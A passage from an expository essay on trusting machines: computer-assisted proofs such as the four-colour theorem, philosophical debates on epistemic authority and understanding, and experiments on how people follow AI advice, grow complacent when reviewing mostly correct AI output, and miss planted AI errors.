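4. Conclude that the map never needed a fifth colour, which contradicts the assumption.

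Kempe's list had only six arrangements, but his method of adjusting the colours failed for a region with five neighbours. Nobody discovered this for 11 years. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed a proof with 1,482 arrangements, and needed a computer to check them.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this computer proof changed what "proof" means. As Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct his reasoning in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, traditional proofs convince people, can be written out formally, and are surveyable, meaning roughly that a person can go through and check them. Nobody could check all of the computer's calculations in a lifetime, so mathematicians have to trust the machine, based on experience with how such machines behave. Tymoczko concluded that the proof contained something like an experiment, and that people knew the theorem partly from experience,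 as they know results in natural science.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if Teller can't follow it, and he saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker questioned whether anything had changed, because a person who does a long calculation also relies on experience, such as experience of how often people make mistakes. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that knowledge of the theorem was partly empirical, but thought a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a human's.

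Kempe's mistake supports Prawitz on this point. Anyone could read through Kempe's argument, but for 11 years that wasn't enough to expose the error. Appel recalled that in an audience at Berkeley in 1977, people over 40 could not believe that a computer proof was correct, while people under 40 could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was.

So a proof that no one can survey can give at least as good grounds for believing a theorem as one that people can read, but it may not explain the theorem as well. Secco and Pereira take from O. Bradley Bassler a distinction between local surveyability, which is being able to check each step, and global surveyability, which is being able to see why the steps together prove the theorem. A reader can understand why Kempe's strategy would work without checking any of the 1,482 arrangements, while someone else could check arrangements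 for months without seeing what they were for.

### Thurston on what mathematicians want

William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof. He thought people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He compared them to beginners with a computer who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that the list isn't what they wanted. He argued that the measure of success in mathematics is whether it helps people understand and think more clearly.

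Thurston's best evidence is something that went wrong early in his own career. He quickly proved major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published the most important ones. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". He thought interesting questions remained. But his papers assumed background that few readers had, and he had supposed that people wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject themselves and get some credit for theorems.

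Later, when he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent explanatory notes to about 1,200 people. Readers found them inspiring, but told him their seminars had spent weeks working out the details of a single passage.

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted the essay, objected strongly in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*. They called Thurston a mathematician of "extraordinary power" who should be careful about generalising from his own experience to what others need. They had in mind one of his great insights. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) quotes their earlier complaint that he had never fully published a proof of it, so that for many people it became "a roadblock rather than an inspiration".

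Thurston answered that he had checked that proof thoroughly and was not asking for lower standards. That seems fair, but it doesn't quite meet the objection, because other people needed something they could check for themselves, however well he understood the proof.

Mathematicians seem to want to understand a result even when they no longer doubt it. The algebraist Efim Zelmanov writes in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) that if he couldn't see the big ideas in a computer-approved proof, he would probably keep working on the problem as though nobody had solved it. Carsten Thomassen helped produce a new computer proof of the four-colour theorem in 2026, with 8,202 arrangements. He told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof without a computer and would never stop thinking about it.

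Thomassen's own proof, however, shows that a computer proof can also add to understanding. No one could check it by hand, but it revealed structure in maps that earlier proofs had not. It also led to a much faster way of colouring maps, in which the number of steps for n regions grows roughly as n log n instead of n².

*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) goes further than Thurston and argues that a proof has epistemic value only if it adds to mathematicians' understanding. That is probably too strong because, as the paper acknowledges, knowing that a theorem is true can help in proving others, even if nobody understands why it is true. The certified Riemann proof could help in the same way.

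Working to understand a machine's proof can lead to new results, though. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes how Liam Price, working with an AI model, obtained a solution to one of Paul Erdős's problems in spring 2026. Two mathematicians interpreted the solution and made it readable, and a larger group then expanded it into a paper. The key idea also gave a cleaner proof of another of Erdős's conjectures. This illustrates Hills's fourth ability, since the mathematicians could now use the reasons in a different case.

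### When a better judge should replace one's own reasons

Most of what anyone knows comes from other people. Landes and colleagues give the example of learning from a physicist that matter has more than four phases. Almost everyone who believes this does so without having tested it, and it would be strange to call them irresponsible.

Linda Zagzebski defends a demanding version of this idea, known as pre-emption. A review of her book *Epistemic Authority* quotes her as saying that an authority's belief gives her a reason that "replaces my other reasons" and is "not simply added to them". She counts someone as an authority if she has good grounds to think they are more likely than she is to get the question right. She might still think about her old reasons, but her belief would no longer be based on them.

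Some arithmetic shows the appeal of deferring. Imagine a doctor who answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a patient who answers 70 correctly, with unrelated mistakes. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the doctor will be right on 27 of those. A patient who always defers gets 90 right. A patient who overrules the doctor in a roughly random half of their disagreements gets about 80. The patient's own reasons help only if they show which 7 disagreements the patient is right about.

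The obvious worry is that the authority might say something absurd. Jäger (2022), in a handbook chapter also called *Epistemic Authority*, discusses a previously sensible doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. If the patient's own reasons no longer count, it is unclear what could justify refusing.

Thomas Grundmann, who defends pre-emption, replies that the patient can still use reasons from outside medicine to decide whether the doctor remains an authority. Other doctors may disagree, the doctor's advice may contradict itself, or it may imply something false in another field. The patient therefore has good grounds to refuse the 4,000 pills, but has less protection against a dose that is only twice what it should be, unless the patient asks another doctor.

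In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Jäger raised a different problem, which arises when a person and an authority already agree. Suppose a student has proved a theorem and then hears that her professor believes it too. Pre-emption seems to require her to base her belief on the professor's belief instead of on her proof. A defender could say that she keeps the proof for understanding and changes only the basis of her belief, but it is hard to see what she gains by the change. *To preempt or not to preempt* rejects any general rule here, whether to replace one's own reasons with the authority's or to add the authority's to them.

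If Zagzebski is right, people using an AI that is more reliable than they are should spend less time examining its argument and more time examining its record. But the record has to cover the right kind of question. Thousands of correct answers to tax questions justify deferring to an AI on tax, but they give less reason to defer to it on whether to sell the family business.

### Whether an explanation can pass on understanding

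Zagzebski does not think deference gives people understanding. Malfatti, another philosopher, quotes her as writing that nobody can give another person understanding, except that a good teacher can sometimes do so indirectly by recreating the conditions that produce it. Hills similarly thinks understanding is more like knowing how to swim, which people learn by practice and not by hearing how it is done.

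Hazlett examines this pessimism for ordinary explanations, leaving moral and mathematical ones aside. One argument for it is that understanding is an intellectual achievement, while being told something is not. Critics reply that understanding can be effortless. If you come home to find a pillow in shreds and the dog chewing a piece of it, you understand at once what happened. And learning from testimony can be hard work, for example when an expert is explaining an unfamiliar field. The listener has to grasp what the speaker means and judge whether the speaker is reliable.

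People often already have most of the abilities they need to handle the next case and lack only a fact. This weakens the pessimists' strongest point, which is that reading an explanation doesn't give anyone those abilities. If a neighbour had phoned to say that the dog had got at the pillow, you would have understood just as well, because you already know about dogs and pillows. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* similarly argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when speaker and listener cooperate and the listener does not merely defer.

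Thurston could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. With other parts it was the other way round. So whether an AI's explanation helps someone understand probably depends as much on the reader as on the explanation. An experienced engineer may need only one sentence to understand why a bridge design fails, while a new colleague could read the same sentence, agree with it and be no better at judging the next bridge.

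### What moves people who ask AI for moral advice

Landes and colleagues ran three studies in the UK to test whether people who take an AI's moral advice respond to its reasons or mostly defer. In the first, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by the AI model GPT-4o. Some people saw arguments for the generous option and others saw arguments for the selfish one. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a man with a philosophy doctorate.

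Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale. Those who saw selfish advice answered roughly 13 points closer to the selfish end than those who saw generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but attributing the advice to him did not significantly change their answers.

In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried out the adviser, called AdviceAI, on other problems, and then saw its advice on the dilemma. On the other problems, AdviceAI gave some people useful advice and others ridiculous advice, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work. Those who got the ridiculous advice rated AdviceAI far lower, but the researchers found no sign that this made its advice on the dilemma less persuasive.

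In the third study, all 663 people saw a recommendation to choose the selfish option, such as selling the laptop online. One group then read sensible reasons for it. A second group read a neutral restatement of the dilemma instead of reasons, and a third read nonsensical reasons, including a warning that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated.

Sensible reasons worked no better than none. Across those two groups, the average answer moved about 8 points towards the selfish end. Nonsense reasons backfired, moving the average about 7 points the other way, although the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it. They conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it seems good enough. People who saw sensible reasons said the reasons had made them rethink more, though they moved no further than people who saw none.

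Another possible explanation is that people supplied the argument themselves, because the restatement reminded them that the laptop could sell for $300, which is the main reason for selling it online. The studies also recorded people's verdicts and opinions of the advice, not whether they could apply the reasons to a new case.

Other experiments have produced results similar to those of Landes and colleagues, though. They report that Sebastian Krügel and others independently found that adding a short justification didn't make ChatGPT's advice more persuasive in a dilemma about sacrificing someone's life. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that people trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still tended to move towards the AI's advice.

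People seem to care about reasons when they choose whom to ask. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and then offered each person three AI advisers. The most popular, with 40% of choices, appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. Perhaps people wanted an adviser that would use their own values to challenge them. The preference weakened when they imagined using the advisers for new tasks. When the AI would act on their behalf, 38% of choices were for no adviser.

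### What the arguments mean for the four purposes

Zagzebski's argument is mainly about getting correct answers and whose record should make people confident in them. Someone who needs only a correct answer and grounds for confidence in it has little reason to work through a question that a much better judge has already settled. Tymoczko and his critics argued about well-founded confidence, which a computer can provide without anyone reading the whole proof.

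Thurston, Hazlett and Hills are all concerned with understanding, though Hazlett is more open than Thurston to the idea that a good explanation can provide it. Hills's argument also has implications for whether someone can answer for a judgement. If the woman sells her laptop online and her uncle asks why, she can tell him that the AI recommended it. That explains how she decided, but it doesn't give him a reason he could accept or dispute.

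In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, the same AI model wrote the case for keeping the promise and the case for breaking it, and people leaned towards whichever one they read. This raises a problem about confidence, because anyone who simply deferred would have had equally good-looking grounds for the opposite answer if they had read the other case.

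## How attention falls when a system is usually right

Participants in those moral advice studies read only a few pieces of advice. Someone who reviews AI output for work may read hundreds of answers a week, nearly all of them right, and this affects how carefully they read the next one.

Suppose a bookkeeper reviews invoices that an AI has entered into a company's accounts. In the first week she opens every invoice and finds a few mistakes. By the third month she hasn't found one for weeks, so she opens the large invoices and skims the rest. Most of the entries she skims are right, and if one is wrong nobody tells her, because finding it was her job. Then a supplier changes the layout of its invoices, the AI starts adding the tax twice, and she approves the wrong amounts for two months.

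This is automation complacency, and it builds up because skipping a check usually has no visible consequences. In their 2010 review of research on complacency and automation bias, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey describe a loop in which careless monitoring reinforces itself as long as nothing bad results. An obvious failure makes people careful again, at least for a while. The bookkeeper's clean record is also poor evidence that the AI is reliable, since it would look much the same if the AI had been making mistakes she no longer caught.

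### Steady and varying automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunction the routine missed.

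The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than the others.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of changes in the system's reliability. They could evidently recognise a failure when they were looking for one. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention. Their review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and found that simple practice did not eliminate it.

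Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite an earlier review which found that people over-rely on automation even when they have only one task. The review also found that mental load matters more than the number of tasks, and that people are more likely to trust a system unduly when its output is harder to verify. A lawyer with a single 90-page contract to approve may therefore be in much the same position as the people in the simulator, who also had to keep an aircraft level. Ten years before the simulator study, Bainbridge had warned that even motivated people can't watch a display on which little happens for much more than half an hour. That limit may matter less for the lawyer, who can take breaks.

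Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected in 2004 that "complacency" only renames the outcome. For example, an investigator finds that an operator missed a warning, concludes that the operator was complacent, and then uses that to explain the miss. If the only sign of complacency is the miss, the explanation is circular and no evidence could count against it.

That is a good objection to many accident reports. It has less force against the 1993 experiment, in which the researchers changed something beforehand and compared how many failures people then missed. But they recorded what people detected and inferred from this where their attention had gone. The better reply, which Parasuraman and Manzey also make, is to measure attention separately, for example by recording where people look. Researchers can then check whether people who looked less also missed more, though sometimes people who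 missed a problem will have looked straight at it.

### Rare errors and willing searchers

People also miss rare things when no automation is involved and they are trying to find them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures, a bit like the contents of a suitcase on an airport scanner. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did. They also took much less time to decide that a display had no tool when tools were rare.

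The two main explanations are that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and that they want stronger evidence before reporting a find. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically reduces false alarms as well as correct detections, as one would expect if people wanted stronger evidence. Some misses may also be hasty responses, since people in a later experiment often caught their own mistakes when they could correct their last response. An "undo" button could help a reviewer who clicks "accept" too quickly, but it won't help one who never read the faulty paragraph.

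A reviewer can sensibly want stronger evidence before she investigates an answer from an AI that is rarely wrong. In an invented example, a vague citation appears in 50% of an AI's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If 10% of answers are wrong, then out of 1,000 answers, 50 wrong ones and 45 right ones will have a vague citation. A reviewer who follows up on vague citations will find an error about half the time. If only 1% of answers are wrong, 5 wrong answers and about 50 right ones will have a vague citation, so she will find an error about one time in eleven. She may reasonably stop following up on vague citations, but she will then miss errors she used to catch.

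People's chance of catching an error seems to depend on how common that kind of error is, as well as how common errors are overall. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by people playing a game about airport security. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

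Players of a game have little at stake, but Mitroff thinks many real searches are like this. About 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, and one sign of it, a distortion in the tissue's structure, appears in fewer than 0.05%. The percentages may not carry over from searching pictures to reading text. If the pattern does, someone who corrects wrong dates in AI-written summaries every day could still miss the one summary in 2,000 that reverses a study's conclusion.

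### When a check is worth making

Nobody can check everything, so missing some errors isn't always a sign of doing the job badly. Whether a check is worth making depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the answer is wrong;
- d, the chance that checking finds the error if there is one;
- L, the loss if the error gets through;
- c, the cost of checking.

A check saves something only if the answer is wrong and the reviewer finds the error. It therefore saves p × d × L on average, and is worth making when that is greater than c.

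Suppose a check finds half of all errors, an error costs $1,000 and a check costs $10 of someone's time. If 10% of answers are wrong, checking one saves 0.10 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $50 on average, which is well above the cost of the check. If 1% are wrong, it saves only $5, so the check isn't worth making. The break-even error rate is the cost of a check divided by the average amount it saves when an answer is wrong, which here is $10 ÷ (0.5 × $1,000), or 2%. If an error would cost $10,000, a check saves $50 on average even when only 1% of answers are wrong. The bookkeeper was following a rough version of this rule when she kept opening the large invoices.

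The rule assumes that checking does no harm, but reviewers sometimes "correct" answers that were right. If 99% of answers are right, the reviewer wrongly changes just 1% of those, and each of these mistakes also costs $1,000, the average loss is 0.99 × 0.01 × $1,000, or about $10 per answer, which is twice what the check saves by catching real errors.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this kind of reasoning to criticise research on complacency. Someone who monitors several things has to look away from one to look at another, so even an ideal monitor will check a very reliable system only occasionally and will sometimes miss a failure. To show that an operator was complacent, researchers would have to work out how often the operator should have looked and then show that the operator looked less often.

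They are right that a miss on its own proves nothing. Their account also fits the finding that people caught failures when they had nothing else to do, because checking then takes almost no attention from other work. It is harder for them to explain why, in the 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people were worse at catching failures when the automation's reliability was steady than when it varied. The steady automation was sometimes steadily poor, and people who were sharing out their attention well should have watched it more closely than automation that was poor only half the time. People seem to respond to whether a system's reliability keeps changing as well as to how often it fails.

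A more practical difficulty is that the reviewer has to know p, and can only learn it by checking. Suppose the bookkeeper wants to be fairly sure that fewer than 2% of the AI's entries are wrong. If 2% were wrong and she never overlooked an error, 150 entries chosen at random would all look right only about 5% of the time. If she finds only half of the errors, she needs about 300 entries to be equally sure. She would also have to start again after a change such as the supplier's new layout. So an occasional random check can be worth making even when the errors it's likely to catch wouldn't justify the effort, because she can use the result to judge whether it's still reasonable to skip the other checks.

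### More misses but fewer errors

A reviewer can get worse at catching errors while the work as a whole gets better. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, 10% of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors. That leaves 200 of the 1,000 errors. Now suppose a better system gets only 1% wrong, and the reviewer, now less attentive, catches half of the errors. That leaves 50 of 100. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a system is bad. Even with no review, the better system would leave 100 errors, half as many as the worse system with a careful reviewer.

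A smaller improvement might not be enough. If the new system got 5% wrong and the reviewer again caught only half the errors, 250 would get through, more than before. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, cite a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua with a similar result. More precise AI assessments reduced people's effort by nearly 40%, and overall accuracy was higher with a less precise AI.

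The total also gives every error the same weight. If the better system's remaining mistakes are mostly strange ones that each do five times as much damage as an ordinary one, 50 of them do more damage than the 200 ordinary ones did.

### Checking numbers that an AI has extracted

The experiments described so far used simulators and pictures. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task much closer to office work. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. Participants had to say whether the figure was correct.

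The researchers chose the figures themselves to control the errors. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. Everyone then saw the same seven figures in random order, four of them wrong, and the researchers scored only these seven. With so many errors, their rarity can't explain what people missed, so the experiment is more informative about what else affects checking.

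Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This extra work led them to reject fewer figures than the others did and to accept more wrong ones. In terms of the rule, the typing requirement increased the effort of finding an error.

Yet these participants were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%), because they also rejected fewer correct figures. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found about the same accuracy in both groups. People will therefore probably accept more answers if a form asks for a reason only when they reject one. That is bad if the main danger is an error getting through, but may not matter much otherwise. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge the answers and another correct them.

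Half of the participants were told that the most accurate 10% would receive a £0.75 bonus, but they did not do meaningfully better than the rest. This is weak evidence against paying for careful review, since the bonus was small and nine out of ten people couldn't get it. The researchers also think participants may already have been doing their best.

Whether the first three figures were right or wrong also made no difference to how many errors people missed later. If any run of correct answers caused complacency, people who began with three should have missed more. But three answers are a very short track record, and in the flight simulation complacency took about 20 minutes to appear. The researchers acknowledge that ten tables may have been too few to show changes that emerge over a longer task.

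Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more of the wrong figures. The sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the right figures. Attitudes can't be assigned at random, so sceptics may differ in some other way that makes them better at the task. Employers should probably also hesitate to choose only sceptics as reviewers, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favours people inclined to reject. The same inclination would do more harm with a system that was nearly always right.

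The kind of error made the largest difference:

| What was wrong with the figure | Share of participants who rejected it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt or invented number, such as one with two digits swapped | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | About 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but applying them took some understanding of how companies report emissions. Participants did even worse with one correct figure that looked wrong unless they knew about two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% judged it correctly. The same people, doing the same job, were very likely to find one kind of error and unlikely to find another, so d in the rule for when to check is not a fixed property of the reviewer.

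Inattention doesn't seem to explain these failures. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. This supports Dekker and Hollnagel, because an investigator who saw only the missed errors might easily have called these people complacent. However, in an analysis that accounted for attitudes and other differences between people, those who spent longer on the whole task missed fewer errors and were more accurate, but also rejected more correct figures.

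The study had no group that worked without the AI's figures, so it can't show whether seeing them made people better or worse at reading the tables.

### Less effort when the AI is confident

The emissions figures came with no indication of how likely each was to be right, but Agarwal and colleagues gave people this information. In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Beside each statement was the probability that it was true, according to the AI model GPT-4o. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true, and they explained this to participants. People could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a better chance of winning $20 if their own probability estimates were accurate.

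Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Some of that difference could be because statements that are easy for an AI are also easier for people. To account for this, each participant in the second stage judged some statements with the AI's probability on the screen and others without it.

| | Without the AI's probability | With it |
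|---|---|---|
| Average time per statement | 48 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Said they had used an outside source | 69% of statements | 63% |
| Clicked the search link provided | 42% of statements | 37% |

The reduction was larger when the AI was confident. Seeing its probability saved people about 7 seconds on statements it rated more than 75% likely to be true, but only about 1 second on statements it rated between 25% and 75%. These times measure effort directly and don't depend on whether anyone made a mistake, so they avoid the circular reasoning Dekker and Hollnagel complained about.

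The lost effort did little damage overall. The researchers estimated how often people would have been right using only what they had found out for themselves. Seeing the AI's probability lowered that estimate by about 0.1 percentage points overall, too little to distinguish from no change. The clearest drop, of 2.7 points, was on statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true.

If the AI's probabilities are accurate, a statement it rates 95% likely to be true has a 5% chance of being false, while one it rates 50% is equally likely to be true or false. A person with limited time should spend more of it on the second statement. Participants did this, so it is hard to call their behaviour complacency.

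If anything, participants trusted the AI too little. When it rated a statement below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have been right more often if they had accepted its rating. They checked these statements less than the others, but still overruled the AI too often. The researchers think this was mainly because participants were overconfident in what they had found out for themselves, rather than because they thought too little of the AI.

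As AI improves, human effort is worthwhile in fewer cases. In August 2026 Agarwal and colleagues calculated how their results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with access to the web. The most accurate arrangement would have people judge 45.5% of the statements with GPT-4o but only 13.9% with the newer model, leaving the rest to the AI. With the newer model, people's help would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over letting the AI decide everything. This assumes that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

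## How a wrong AI answer changes the reviewer's answer

Agarwal and colleagues told people how likely each AI answer was to be right. Most AI answers come without that estimate, and a wrong one can look much like a right one. A reviewer who reads a wrong answer may catch it. If she accepts it but would have made the same mistake alone, the AI did little harm. The worst case is that she accepts it when she would have been right without it.

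### Planting the errors

Records of ordinary AI use can't easily separate these cases, because questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. Reviewers who do badly on the questions an AI gets wrong might have done just as badly without it. Some researchers therefore decide at random whether the AI will be right about a given question, and have other people answer the same questions without AI.

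Suppose 50% of people answer a question correctly alone, 80% after seeing a right AI answer and 30% after seeing a wrong one, so the catch rate is 30%. The right answer raised accuracy by 30 points and the wrong answer lowered it by 20. Without the group that worked alone, researchers would know only that accuracy differed by 50 points between the other two groups. They couldn't tell how much of that difference was help from the right answer and how much was harm from the wrong one. Several studies of professionals have no group that worked alone.

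### Seven puzzles and a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first study, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 could choose to consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on the same screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

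People working alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong. These figures include questions on which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total.

When people opened the chat, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. The second figure exaggerates the AI's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway, so the fall in accuracy is a better guide. People opened the chat on 52.8% of the questions for which it had a wrong answer. If the AI made no difference on the questions where they didn't open it, the overall fall of 14.3 points means accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions where they did. So roughly a third of those who followed a wrong answer would otherwise have been right.

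Afterwards, participants rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. The average was 65.3 for people who had worked alone and 77.0 for people with the chatbot. Some extra confidence was reasonable, since the chatbot's right answers helped more than its wrong ones hurt. Averaging people's accuracy when the chatbot was right (71.0%) and when it was wrong (31.5%) gives about 51%, 5 points better than working alone. But confidence was nearly 12 points higher, and it was not significantly lower among people whose chatbot happened to be wrong more often.

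People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

### Time limits, pay and feedback

In the second study, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which served as a baseline. A 30-second limit lowered accuracy on that puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among the 315 people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit answered 71.3% of puzzles correctly when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Without the limit, the figures were 80.0% and 20.4%.

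Hurried people with a good adviser did much better than unhurried people working alone. However, the frequent users had chosen to consult the AI. They trusted AI more than the other participants did and enjoyed hard thinking less, so other people might not do as well or as badly with the same chatbot.

The third study tested whether incentives and feedback would make people more careful. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious.

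| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback raised accuracy in all three situations, including the one without AI. A wrong AI answer still lowered the paid group's accuracy by about 19 points compared with working alone, and the unpaid group's by about 12. The difference between the groups may be chance, since each person answered only one puzzle without AI, but the harm clearly remained when people tried harder.

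Shaw and Nave observed people adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it. An accountant who uses a calculator offloads the addition, but she will recheck it if the total for office stationery comes to $4 million.

The distinction is useful but hard to measure. Across the three studies, when someone consulted the AI and it was wrong, the researchers counted following its answer as surrender (73.2% of cases) and rejecting it for the right answer as offloading (19.7%). In the other 7.1%, people rejected the AI's answer but were still wrong. This measure counts people as surrendering even if they checked the wrong answer carefully and found it convincing, and as offloading even if they ignored the AI and solved the puzzle themselves, although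 they handed nothing over. Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about "complacency" applies here too, because the researchers infer what people were thinking from whether they got the answer right.

### The disappearing "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether an answer is right should usually say so, so that someone else can look at it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured whether people would rather have given no answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. The paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, reports five experiments with 3,132 people.

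All five experiments used the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, and the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always answered incorrectly. Participants could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know". In the first four, they chose whether to see the AI's answer, and in the last it appeared automatically.

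| Experiment | People | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: stored AI answers | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2: confidence ratings added | 812 | 17% | 1% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| 4: AI answer always on screen | 853 | 35% | 1% |

The figures for the last three experiments are for people with no money at stake. The other half of the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. These incentives made people somewhat more willing to decline in the third experiment, and in the fourth when they could see the AI's answer. In the fourth, people with money at stake declined 39% of the time without AI and 7% with it.

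In that experiment, paid participants who saw the AI's answers got about 14% of the questions right and 79% wrong, losing an average of 6.4 cents per question. Those without AI got 27% right and 34% wrong, losing less than a cent per question. Both groups would have done better by saying "I don't know" every time, but the group with AI rarely did.

The second experiment also measured confidence, again from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. With money at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. People who declined to answer presumably gave low ratings, which would lower the average for the group without AI. But even if they had all chosen zero, those who did answer in the unpaid group without AI would have averaged only about 36.

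However, across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people with AI gave correct answers 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The scoring may have widened that gap. One question asked what vehicle a character drives, and the accepted answers included "a car". Someone with a vague memory could get credit for that, but someone who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" presumably could not. The scoring can't explain why people with AI so rarely declined to answer, though.

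### Doctors who had trained with AI

Doctors usually care whether they are right, while people answering film trivia for pennies may not care much. Doctors also know more about their subject than most people know about animated films.

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

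Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each person was in. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. Physicians with flawed advice were also less likely to name the right diagnosis as their first choice, by 18.3 points after adjustment.

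So training did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice. We don't know whether they would have done better without AI, because nobody in the trial worked without it. If such physicians would have scored 73% alone, the flawed advice was no worse for them overall than no advice.

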